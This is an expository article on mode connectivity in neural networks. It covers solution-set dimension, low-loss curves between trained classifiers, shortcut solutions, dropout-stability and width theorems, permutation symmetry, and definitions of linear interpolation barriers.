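# Linear mode connectivity and permutation symmetry: are the solutions of a neural network one region or many?

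## Training loss, parameter space and the set of solutions

Two trained neural networks are mode connected if the parameters of one can be changed continuously into those of the other without spoiling performance on the training data along the way. Linear mode connectivity is the stricter case in which the change follows a straight line. Both ideas bear on whether all the parameter settings that fit a given dataset form one region or many. Permutation symmetry complicates this question because a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so two networks that look far apart may differ only in the order of their units.

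### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each kind of animal that might be in it. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results together with an adjustable constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. (The constants count as weights from here on.) Once the architecture is fixed, meaning the number of neurons and the connections between them, the weights determine what the network does. A network with n weights is therefore a point in a space with n axes, called its parameter space, and changing the weights moves that point.

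Training needs a score. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write the usual one, the training loss, as an average over the m examples in the training data:

L(θ) = (1/m) · [ ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_θ(x_m), y_m) ]

Here θ is the full list of weights, f_θ(x) is the network's output on input x, y is the output the designer wants for that input, and ℓ is a penalty for the gap between f_θ(x) and y, such as the squared difference. The formula includes nothing else about what the designer wants, so a network that gives the right outputs on the m examples has a low loss however it computes them.

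Gradient descent starts from random weights, finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this many thousands of times. Finding the exact direction over a large dataset takes a lot of computation, so in practice engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the direction at each step from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is noisy, and two runs with different random starts, or with the examples in a different order, end at different points.

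Large language models are trained in stages. The AI company DeepSeek (2026) reports that it first pretrained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). It then trained separate copies further on mathematics, coding and other specialities, and finally trained one model to reproduce what the specialists do. Further training of an already trained model is called fine-tuning. It starts from the point in parameter space where pretraining stopped, but the new data change the loss at every point.

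### How large is the set of solutions?

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) defines a minimizer as a setting of the weights whose loss on the dataset is below a small number ε. Here, a solution is any such setting, and the solution set is all the solutions for a given architecture, dataset and threshold. The definition uses a threshold because training stops before it reaches an exact minimum, and because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, stays above zero at every finite setting of the weights. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) instead uses exact minimizers, which are easier to count.

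In a very simple case, a model outputs a weighted sum of its D inputs and has a single training example, in which every input is 1 and the right answer is 1. The loss is (w₁ + … + w_D − 1)², which is zero exactly when the weights add up to 1. This is one equation in D unknowns, so its solutions form a flat surface of D − 1 dimensions. With three weights, the surface is a plane. A second independent example would reduce the solutions to a line, and a third would reduce them to a point.

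The same count applies to nonlinear networks. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, considered a network with n weights and one output, trained on m examples. The network is over-parameterized, meaning that n is larger than m. The weights that fit one example exactly typically form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. The exact solutions lie where all m surfaces cross, and m surfaces in general position cross in a set of dimension n − m. Cooper proved that the exact solutions have this dimension, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. The proof assumes a squared loss and a smooth activation function. At each exact solution where the surfaces cross in general position, the loss curves upward along m directions and is flat, to second order, along the other n − m.

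A follow-up paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), gives the dimension as n − bm when each example has b outputs. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) states that m data points impose at most m constraints, so at least n − m directions remain free locally. For example, Böttcher and Wheeler's *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) uses a version of ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, with 855,770 weights. It was trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. Ten outputs per image make 500,000 constraints, which would leave a solution surface of 355,770 dimensions. This is only a rough guide, because such networks normally have an activation function with a corner and a cross-entropy loss, and both fall outside Cooper's assumptions.

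The theorem also allows the set of solutions to be empty. Cooper could rule this out only for networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, which is far wider than networks used in practice. According to the follow-up paper, exact solutions probably appear at much smaller widths.

The count gives the dimension of the solution set but does not determine how many pieces it has. A network with one input, one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity has output w₁w₂x. If it is trained to return 1 when x is 1, the exact solutions satisfy w₁w₂ = 1. They form a curve, as n − m = 2 − 1 predicts, but the curve has two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Every path between the branches passes through a point where w₁w₂ is zero and the loss is 1. Huang and Deng describe the minimizers of heavily over-parameterized networks as typically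 forming connected surfaces. The count alone cannot show that the surfaces are connected, so they also rely on experiments that found curved low-loss paths and on a theorem about sufficiently over-parameterized networks.

This counting does not cover a model trained on more data than it can fit exactly. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings, which can only be memorized, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. They mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, around 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, that model could store less than 4 gigabytes, and text cannot be compressed two-thousandfold to fit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with about twenty training tokens per weight, is in the same position. When constraints outnumber weights, n − m is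 negative and, generically, no exact solution is expected to exist. A solution set in the threshold sense still exists if the threshold is slightly above the lowest loss the model can reach, but Cooper's theorem does not describe its shape. The count can become relevant again in fine-tuning. A few thousand examples impose very few constraints on billions of weights, so the fine-tuning loss, taken alone, may well have an enormous surface of exact solutions.

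### Why pictures of the landscape mislead

Textbooks and talks often draw the loss as a landscape, with two weights (or two combinations of weights) as the horizontal axes and the loss as the height. Solutions are valley floors separated by hills. For the two-weight network above, the landscape has two valleys with a ridge between them. If the network has a second hidden neuron, its output for x = 1 is w₁w₂ + w₃w₄, and a path of zero loss connects the two valleys. Along this path, w₃ and w₄ first grow from 0 to 1 while w₁ and w₂ shrink from 1 to 0, keeping the output at 1. Then w₁ and w₂ become negative while w₃ and w₄ shrink back to 0, again keeping the output at 1. The original picture is still a correct slice of the new landscape, taken where w₃ and w₄ are both zero. It shows the ridge but not the path around it, which runs through nonzero values of w₃ and w₄.

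A plot of a real network's loss leaves out nearly all of parameter space. A common method is to pick two random directions from a trained network and plot the loss along them. Random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) gives their expected cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, as roughly √(2/(πn)) in n dimensions, or about 0.0008 for a million weights. The path that training takes through parameter space occupies only a few dimensions, so a random slice captures almost none of it.

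Random slices also hide directions in which the loss falls. The curvature in such a slice is a kind of average over all directions, so a minority of downward ones does not show. Böttcher and Wheeler tested this at a saddle point of an artificial function with well over a thousand directions, where the surface curved upward along a modest majority and downward along most of the rest. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random two-dimensional slices showed a saddle. In the others, the point looked like a minimum or a maximum. The same thing happened with trained networks. Random slices through ResNet-56 showed a bowl, while slices along specially chosen directions revealed a way down. In DenseNet-121, a larger classifier, following such a direction led to a training loss more than ten times lower than where training had stopped, but the loss on test images was high. *Large Scale Structure of Neural Network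 Loss Landscapes* (2019) describes a related illusion in a model landscape built from extended wedges of low loss, where every solution looks like the bottom of a round well when probed in random directions.

Choosing the slice carefully creates the opposite problem, because a determined search can find nearly any picture. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a search for planes on which the loss of a small image classifier forms a chosen shape. The search succeeded for every shape of adequate size that the experimenters tried. In *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019) proved that this must be possible in any large enough network. Their proof cuts some first-layer neurons off from the input, so that only the adjustable constants of those neurons still matter. These constants then act as extra inputs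 to the later layers, and a big enough network can compute any smooth function of its inputs, including one that makes the loss follow a chosen pattern. A refined version places a near-perfect solution inside the pattern. A ridge in one slice is therefore weak evidence that two solutions lie in separate regions, since it shows only that one way across is blocked.

### Cows, grass and two kinds of solution

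Solutions with equally low training loss are not equally good in use. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-tagging service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. The natural explanation is that cows in training photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the cow itself does.

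The same paper has stronger evidence than a few tagged photographs. It reports results for a classifier trained on wildlife pictures from automatic cameras at ten sites, then tested at those sites and at nine new ones in the same region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new sites was still more than twice as high, so scenery in the wide frame cannot be the whole cause. Lighting and camera type also change from site to site.

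In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, such as the grass in pictures of cows. Testing on held-out data from the same source does not expose the shortcut, because those pictures contain the same grass. Exposing it takes shifted data, meaning inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as cows on beaches. In their toy example, a small network had to tell stars from moons, and could do so by shape, by the number of white pixels or by the object's position in the image. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. Nothing in the training data marked position as the wrong choice, and they acknowledge that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

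An intended solution is a setting of the weights that has low training loss and also behaves as the designer wanted on inputs the training data did not cover. A loophole solution also has low training loss, but achieves it in a way the designer did not want, such as by using a shortcut. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) treats both as points in parameter space that perform well on the training distribution but behave differently on shifted data. It lists cases from vision, language processing and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

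Suppose the adding-up model of Araya and colleagues has two inputs, one that is 1 when the picture contains a cow's shape and one that is 1 when it contains grass. In the single training picture both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 1, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 is an exact solution. The intended solution, (1, 0), uses only shape, while (0, 1) uses only grass. For a cow at the beach, the shape input is 1 and the grass input is 0, so the first solution outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. A straight line of exact solutions joins them, and from (1, 0) to (0, 1) the model gets steadily worse on the beach picture while the training loss stays at zero. This small linear example doesn't establish whether anything similar holds in a network with a million weights and many layers, where the solutions could just as well form a two-branched curve like the one in the other toy model.

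Lubana and colleagues ask whether low-loss paths connect two image classifiers that both have low training loss, one relying on the background and the other, as intended, on the object's shape. If the two kinds of solution lie in separate regions with high loss in between, a network that has reached either kind will tend to stay with it, at least while the data remain the same. If they lie in one region, noise in gradient descent or later fine-tuning could move a network in small steps from relying on shape to relying on the background, with no sign of the change in the training loss.

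## Low-loss curves between separately trained networks

When two networks are trained separately from different random weights, the loss usually climbs very high along the straight line between them. Before 2018, this supported the picture of solutions as separate valley floors. In 2018, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*) and Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*) independently found curves between such networks along which the training loss stays close to its value at the ends.

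Earlier work had suggested the same for small networks. According to Garipov and colleagues, Freeman and Bruna had traced low-loss paths for a digit classifier and a small language model, but struggled to reach 80% test accuracy on the harder CIFAR-10 images. Draxler and colleagues mention a study of networks with one hidden layer, in which high barriers separated the solutions when there were three hidden neurons but disappeared when there were more.

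### How to find a curve

Garipov and colleagues turn the search for a path into an ordinary training run. They hold the two trained networks, w_A and w_B, fixed at the ends and add a third point θ that can move. This point is itself a full list of weights for the same architecture, and it starts halfway between the two ends. In the simplest version, the path runs straight from w_A to θ and then straight from θ to w_B. If t measures progress from 0 to 1, the network at t is

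φ(t) = (1 − 2t)·w_A + 2t·θ, for t up to ½

φ(t) = (2 − 2t)·θ + (2t − 1)·w_B, for t from ½ on

A smooth alternative, the quadratic Bezier curve, bends toward θ without passing through it:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²·w_A + 2t(1 − t)·θ + t²·w_B

Each training step picks a random t, builds the network φ(t) and updates only θ by stochastic gradient descent on that network's loss. The coefficient of θ in the formula scales the update. For example, on the bent line, the network at t = ¼ is half w_A and half θ, so θ receives half the gradient. After many steps, θ settles where the average loss over the path is low. One pass through the training data usually takes less than 50% longer than in normal training.

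A low average could hide a narrow spike, so the experimenters also evaluated 121 evenly spaced points on each finished curve and recorded the highest value. Some networks use batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output using averages over the data. Those averages differ from point to point on the curve, so the experimenters recomputed them with an extra pass over the data before testing each point.

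Draxler and colleagues borrowed their method from molecular physics, which uses it to find the easiest route from one stable arrangement of atoms to another. They place a chain of intermediate networks on the straight line between the two trained networks, then lower the loss of each one by moving it only at right angles to the chain. Otherwise the intermediate networks would slide along the chain toward the ends and leave the high-loss stretch in the middle unsampled. The algorithm respaces the chain after every step and adds networks wherever the loss between two neighbours rises well above the level expected from their own losses. Connecting one pair takes about as much computation as training the network once.

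They trained ten networks per architecture and did not need a separate search for each of the 45 pairs. If one path joins A to B and another joins B to C, the two together join A to C, and the highest loss along the combined path is the larger of the two peaks. Each peak found this way is an upper limit, because there may be a lower path that the algorithm did not find. For the same reason, a failed search would not prove that two networks lie in separate regions.

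### How flat the curves are

The table gives results from Garipov and colleagues for two kinds of image classifier. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 16 layers. The ResNets are much deeper and have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. Each entry is the worst value at the two endpoints, on the straight line between them, or on the Bezier curve. The training loss includes a penalty on large weights.

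| Network and dataset | Loss at ends | Loss on line | Loss on curve | Test error at ends | Test error on line | Test error on curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.94 | 0.141 | 29.9% | 99% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% |

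An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so the worst networks on the straight lines are no better than untrained ones. The curves avoid these high losses and are only modestly longer than the straight lines, at 1.55 times the length for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and 2.13 times for ResNet-158.

The same experiments include one language model, a small recurrent network that predicts the next word of newspaper text. It is scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that would make the next word as hard to predict, so lower is better. Test perplexity is about 79 for the two trained networks and rises to 616 on the straight line between them, but only to 84 on the curve.

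Accuracy alone is a poor test of whether two solutions are connected, because it can stay the same along a path where the training loss becomes high. Take a network without batch normalization that uses the ReLU activation function, which passes positive inputs on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If all its weights shrink toward zero in the right proportions, every output score shrinks by the same factor, so the predicted label doesn't change. A path can therefore shrink one network's weights to zero and then grow the other's from there, losing accuracy only at the single point where all weights are zero. The training loss rises substantially along this path because the scores move so close together that the predicted probabilities become nearly equal. Garipov and colleagues describe this construction to distinguish their own curves from it.

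They also tested whether the networks along a curve make different predictions from the end networks. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, gains accuracy only if its members make different mistakes. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, an ensemble of the two end networks had a test error of 22.0%. An ensemble of 50 networks spaced along a bent line between them reached 21.03%, almost the same as an ensemble of three independently trained networks (21.01%). An ensemble of one end network and the network 40% of the way along the line did as well as an ensemble of both end networks. So the predictions on new images change considerably along the line, even though the training loss hardly changes.

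Draxler and colleagues report similar results on the same two datasets. Their networks do differ, since each misclassifies at most 70% of the test images that another gets wrong. For a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.0005 at the ends of the path and 0.0026 at its highest point, and the test error rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. The worst result among their deep networks was for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, whose loss rose about sevenfold, from 0.043 to 0.298, and whose test error rose from 30.3% to 32.4%. During training, that network's loss doesn't fall below 0.298 until about halfway through.

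Whether the ResNet-56 networks count as connected depends on the threshold that defines a solution. The typical path stays inside the solution set at a threshold of 0.35 but leaves it in the middle at 0.1, although another path may stay inside. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that the parameter settings below "a certain low threshold" form a single connected component, and this claim therefore depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

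Larger networks are easier to connect. When Garipov and colleagues increased the size of one classifier's fully connected layers from 300 to 1,000 neurons, the highest loss on the curve came closer to the loss at its ends, and the curve became straighter. Draxler and colleagues found that the peaks in loss shrank as networks became wider and, especially, deeper. Garipov and colleagues also report that Gotmare and colleagues used the same method to connect networks trained with different optimizers, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules.

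### From curves to volumes

Many different low-loss curves join the same two networks. Garipov and colleagues ran the search twice for one pair of VGG-16 networks that were only 50 apart. Both searches started from the same point, but their bend points ended up 29.6 apart. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) asked whether the space between such curves also has low loss.

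Their building block is the simplex, the simplest solid shape in a given number of dimensions, such as a triangle in two or a tetrahedron in three. Every point in a simplex is a weighted average of its corners. The method starts with separately trained networks as fixed corners and adds connecting points one at a time. It trains each new point to keep the average loss low at random places inside the shape, with a bonus for large volume. Without the bonus, a new point could end up next to an old one and add nothing to the shape.

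With this method, Benton and colleagues joined seven separately trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 through nine connecting points, forming 12 simplexes. To measure how many dimensions such a shape can have, they added connecting points between two networks until its volume collapsed. The eleventh point reduced the volume to about 10⁻⁴, from a maximum of about 10⁵. They sampled 25 networks from each shape, and all of them classified more than 98% of the training images correctly. They conclude that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. This lower bound depends on the search method. Cooper's count of weights minus constraints suggests hundreds of thousands of dimensions for classifiers of this general kind.

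The shape as a whole is not convex. A straight line between two points in the same simplex stays inside it, but each trained network is in its own simplex, and the line between two trained networks passes outside the shape.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim, in *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*. By "low-loss space" they mean the solution set. Their algorithm moves from one trained network toward another in small steps. After each step it rescales the weights of a layer to restore their original spread, because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them, and then trains briefly to lower the loss again. They report paths for LeNet5 (a small digit classifier), ResNet18 and a compact transformer for images, with lower peak loss than the algorithm used in 2018. All the layers of LeNet5 could move at once, but ResNet18 still had a barrier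 in the middle of the path unless its layers moved one at a time, in a carefully chosen order.

These results support a narrower claim than the title's. The networks at the ends of the paths all came from standard training, so the paths show only that the networks training reaches are connected to one another. These experiments would not detect a separate set of solutions that training never reaches.

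Tian and colleagues also find that the low-loss space has as many dimensions as the whole parameter space, and infer that no parameter is redundant in the space as a whole. But the finding follows from defining low loss by a threshold. If the loss is continuous and a network's loss is strictly below the threshold, any small enough change to its weights keeps its loss below the threshold. This would be true even if one of the weights had no effect on the output, so the finding is not evidence against redundancy. It also doesn't conflict with Cooper's count, which concerns exact solutions, because allowing a small error adds nearby points in every direction around the surface of exact solutions.

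### Why the curves exist: spare neurons

Draxler and colleagues explain the curves with a small example. A network with two hidden neurons, which they name Alice and Bob, computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Exchanging Alice and Bob gives a second network that computes the same function. Any gradual change from the first network to the second passes through a network that gets at least one input wrong. Adding a third neuron, Charlie, avoids this. Charlie copies Bob and takes over Bob's output, so Bob can change into a copy of Alice. Alice can then take over from Charlie, which is no longer needed.

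The same manoeuvre can join two networks that have nothing in common, as Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, showed. In a network with one hidden layer of 2k neurons, the output is

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a₂ₖσ(w₂ₖ·x)

where σ is the activation function, wᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, and aᵢ is its output weight. Suppose that network A uses only the first k neurons, so that the other k have an output weight of zero. Suppose also that network B needs only k neurons.

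First, give the idle neurons the input weights of B's neurons. This costs nothing, because neurons with an output weight of zero have no effect on the output, whatever their input weights are. Next, shift the output weights. Multiply A's output weights by 1 − s and give the other half B's output weights multiplied by s, while s grows from 0 to 1. Because the output is a plain sum over neurons, the network now computes

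f_s(x) = (1 − s)·f_A(x) + s·f_B(x)

The usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are convex functions of the output, which means that the loss of a weighted average is never higher than the weighted average of the losses. Hence

L(s) ≤ (1 − s)·L(A) + s·L(B) ≤ the larger of L(A) and L(B)

and there is no barrier. The middle can even be better than both ends. If the right answer is 1, A outputs 1.1 and B outputs 0.8, then the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, while the average output of 0.95 has a squared error of 0.0025.

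At s = 1 the first k neurons are idle and B occupies the other half. If B's neurons were originally in other positions, we can move them to those positions through the idle ones by copying each neuron's input weights to an idle neuron and then gradually transferring its output weight. The two neurons respond identically, so the output stays the same throughout.

In deeper networks, Kuditipudi and colleagues place the two half-width networks side by side, set every connection between them to zero, and combine them only at the output. The full path then has eight straight segments, regardless of depth.

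This argument does not depend on what A and B compute. If A recognizes cows by their shape and B by the grass behind them, the path still exists, provided that both do well on the training pictures. The training loss along it never exceeds the larger of the two end values. Halfway along, the network contains both complete detectors and averages their outputs. For a picture of a cow on a beach, the output moves steadily from A's answer to B's along the path. The weak point of the argument is its assumption that half of the neurons are idle, which is not true of networks trained in the ordinary way.

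### Networks that can do without half their neurons

Kuditipudi and colleagues use a condition called dropout stability, which requires neurons that the network can do without rather than idle neurons. It is named after dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons. A solution is ε-dropout stable if at least half the neurons in each hidden layer can be removed, and the rest rescaled, without raising the loss by more than ε. In deep networks, this must also hold when the removal starts at any later hidden layer and leaves the earlier ones whole. One suitable choice of neurons is enough, so removing a random half may raise the loss by more than ε.

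Their theorem states that a path joins any two ε-dropout-stable solutions of a ReLU network, and that the loss along it exceeds the larger end value by at most ε. The spare-neuron construction gives the middle of the path. The rest of the path connects each full network to its halved version. With one hidden layer, this takes only a gradual change of the output weights, and convexity keeps the loss from rising above the higher of the values at the two ends of that segment. In deeper networks, convexity doesn't guarantee this for changes to the hidden layers. The proof therefore alternates between shifting weights in the output layer, where convexity still applies, and changing the input weights of neurons whose output weights are already zero, which doesn't affect the loss. The number of segments grows in proportion to the depth.

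A second theorem covers networks whose outputs change little when noise enters the hidden layers. It gives a path of ten segments, and the bound on the extra loss shrinks as the layers get wider. A further version needs far fewer removable neurons. If a much narrower network can do the task, each of the two networks only needs enough spare neurons to hold it, and the path passes through the narrow network.

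In their experiments, three-layer convolutional networks with 32 filters per layer (a filter plays the role of a neuron) were fairly dropout stable on handwritten digits, even though they were trained without dropout. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with dropout. The path they constructed kept the loss fairly low, whereas on the straight line the loss rose as high as 2.34 and accuracy fell as low as 10%. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that dropout-stable solutions are connected in deep networks with equally wide hidden layers. It also reports that the networks stochastic gradient descent finds are more dropout stable when they are wider.

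These theorems cover only solutions that are dropout stable, and Kuditipudi and colleagues proved that solutions without this property can be disconnected. For any width, they construct a dataset on which a network with one hidden layer of that width has two perfect solutions, but every path between them passes through imperfect ones. The labels come from a network with only two hidden neurons, so the larger network has plenty of spare capacity. Spare capacity in the architecture is therefore not enough by itself to connect every pair of solutions, and the solutions being connected must also leave some of that capacity unused.

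### Enough width to connect everything

Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, obtained a result for all solutions, at the price of extreme width. A sublevel set contains every parameter setting whose loss is at most some number α, so for a small α it is the solution set. The theorem states that every sublevel set is connected if the following premises hold:

- the network is fully connected, and its first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons, where N is the number of training examples
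- from the second hidden layer on, each layer is narrower than the one before
- the activation function is piecewise linear and always increasing, like Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of replacing them with zero
- the loss is convex in the output, and no two training inputs are identical

For ordinary ReLU, every hidden layer needs at least 2N neurons, which is 100,000 per layer for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Nguyen notes that the result does not directly apply to the convolutional networks in which the 2018 experiments found curves.

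Two years later, *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowered the required width of the first layer from 2N to N + 1 and kept the other premises. The proof again depends on a spare neuron, which is now available because the layer has more neurons than there are training examples. Each first-layer neuron produces a list of N responses, one per training example, and among N + 1 such lists at least one is a weighted sum of the others. Shifting that neuron's output weights onto the others leaves it idle without changing the network's output on any training example. The idle neuron can then take on the weights of a neuron in the target network, and the procedure repeats until the first layers match.

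That list is a weighted sum of the others only on the training inputs. On other inputs, shifting the output weights can change the network's output, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour on new data stays the same when the training loss does.

The conclusion can fail with one neuron fewer. Nguyen shows that a network with one hidden layer of N neurons can have disconnected perfect solutions. The neurons' responses form a square matrix, and for suitable labels the fit can be perfect only if this matrix is invertible, meaning that its determinant is not zero. Swapping two neurons preserves the fit but reverses the sign of the determinant. Any continuous path between the original and swapped networks must therefore pass through a determinant of zero, where the fit is no longer perfect.

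### Counting the pieces

*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same obstacle to count the pieces exactly in linear networks, which have no activation function and multiply the input by l square matrices in turn. The paper assumes that the data have full rank, so a perfect fit requires every matrix to be invertible. Each matrix then has a positive or a negative determinant, and the data fix the sign of the product of all the determinants. That leaves l − 1 signs free, so the exact solutions form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, however wide the layers are. With two layers of one neuron each, the pieces are the two branches of w₁w₂ = 1.

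A skip connection can reduce the number of connected pieces in the set of solutions. A linear network with three layers of one neuron each, trained to return 1 for an input of 1, must satisfy w₃w₂w₁ = 1. The first two weights determine the third and can take any values except those where w₁w₂ = 0. Excluding those values removes both axes from the plane of w₁ and w₂, which leaves four quadrants and therefore four pieces. If a skip connection adds the input back after the second layer, the condition becomes w₃(w₂w₁ + 1) = 1, and the excluded values are those where w₁w₂ = −1. These values form a curve with two branches that divides the plane into three regions, so the solutions form three pieces.

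Zhao and colleagues derive the count from a continuous symmetry. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two successive layers of a linear network leaves the output unchanged. In the two-weight network, this means multiplying w₁ by some number c and dividing w₂ by it. Such symmetries also give explicit low-loss curves without a search. For instance, the solutions (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) lie on the curve (c, 1/c), where the loss is always zero. But at the midpoint of the straight line between them, the output is about 25.5 instead of 1.

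They also prove that, when each layer has at least two neurons, reordering the neurons of one solution can move it into the same piece as any other solution, because swapping two neurons flips the sign of a determinant. They leave open how many pieces the solutions of nonlinear networks form, because counting them would require knowing all the symmetries and how the resulting sets of solutions intersect.

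For nonlinear networks, *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) shows that adding one neuron to each hidden layer can join isolated solutions into a single connected set. The proof starts from the narrowest network that can reach zero loss and assumes that it has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons. A hidden layer of r neurons has r! orderings, so a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 isolated solutions. The extra neuron connects them all by letting neurons swap places without raising the loss. The proof covers smooth activation functions and excludes ReLU.

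Because the result assumes a unique minimal solution, all the copies compute the same function, so joining them does not join an intended solution to a loophole solution. Şimşek and colleagues also prove, for networks with one hidden layer and certain activation functions, that no zero-loss solutions exist outside the connected set. That proof assumes unlimited data covering every possible input, which rules out loophole solutions because they would make errors somewhere in the training set.

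Their experiments also show that a connected set of solutions is not always easy to find. They generated data with a network of four hidden neurons and trained wider networks on it from 50 random starts. Networks with five neurons, which is wide enough for the theorem to apply, reached zero loss from only a fraction of the starts, while networks with 45 neurons reached it consistently.

### Which premises do large language models meet?

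None of these theorems covers a large language model. Nguyen's width conditions fail by a huge margin, because each token of the training text is a separate prediction to fit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on many more tokens than it has weights, so even one neuron per weight would not be enough. A small fine-tuning dataset could bring N below the width of a layer, but the other premises would still fail, because transformers are not fully connected networks with steadily shrinking layers.

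The theorem of Şimşek and colleagues requires zero loss, which no model reaches on ordinary text because the same opening words can continue in several ways. Zhao and colleagues' component count holds only for linear networks, but the symmetry behind it also occurs in language models, where the attention mechanism compares tokens by multiplying two weight matrices, the query and key matrices. This symmetry produces continuous families of weights that compute the same function, so it connects a model to versions of itself with different weights.

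Dropout stability comes closest to applying to language models. They train with cross-entropy, which is convex in the output scores as the argument requires, and the condition sets no requirement on the number of training examples. One could measure dropout stability directly by removing half the neurons in each layer, rescaling the rest and checking how much the loss rises. The rise may well be large for a model trained on far more text than it can memorize, because such a model probably uses most of its neurons. The theorem would then allow an equally large rise along the path.

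Transformers pose a further difficulty. Kuditipudi and colleagues work with fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, in which two half-width networks can operate side by side without affecting each other. In a transformer, the normalization steps compute a common scale from all the units at a given position, so the two halves would interact. Normalizing the halves separately would make the construction work for a model twice as wide. That model could hold any two smaller language models and move from one to the other by blending their output scores.

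## Straight-line interpolation, barriers and the senses of "basin"

Finding a low-loss curve between two trained networks takes a search, but the straight line between them can be computed directly, because every network on it is a weighted average of the two. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss does not rise significantly along this line. Garipov and colleagues showed that the loss usually rises sharply between networks trained from different random initial weights, but networks that share the first part of their training are often linearly mode connected.

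### Measuring a barrier

The barrier between networks θ_A and θ_B is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α from 0 to 1 of { L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − [(1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)] }

The first term is the loss of the network a fraction α of the way from A to B. The square bracket is the loss this network would have if the loss changed at a constant rate from A to B. The barrier is the largest excess of the first over the second. It is never negative, because the excess is zero at both ends.

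Two networks can compute the same function and still have a high barrier between them. With a squared loss, for example, the barrier between the two-weight networks (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) is about 600.

Researchers define barriers in several ways, and the choice can change whether two networks count as having a barrier between them. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses the error rate instead of the loss and subtracts the plain average of the two ends. With that average, unequal ends are enough to create a barrier. If the loss climbs steadily from 0.1 at A to 0.5 at B, the plain average is 0.3 and the barrier is 0.2, whereas the formula above gives zero. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses the weighted average, so unequal ends alone don't create a barrier. But the weighted version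 can still give a barrier when no network on the line is worse than the worse end. If the loss is 0 at A, 0.9 at the midpoint and 1 at B, the barrier is at least 0.4.

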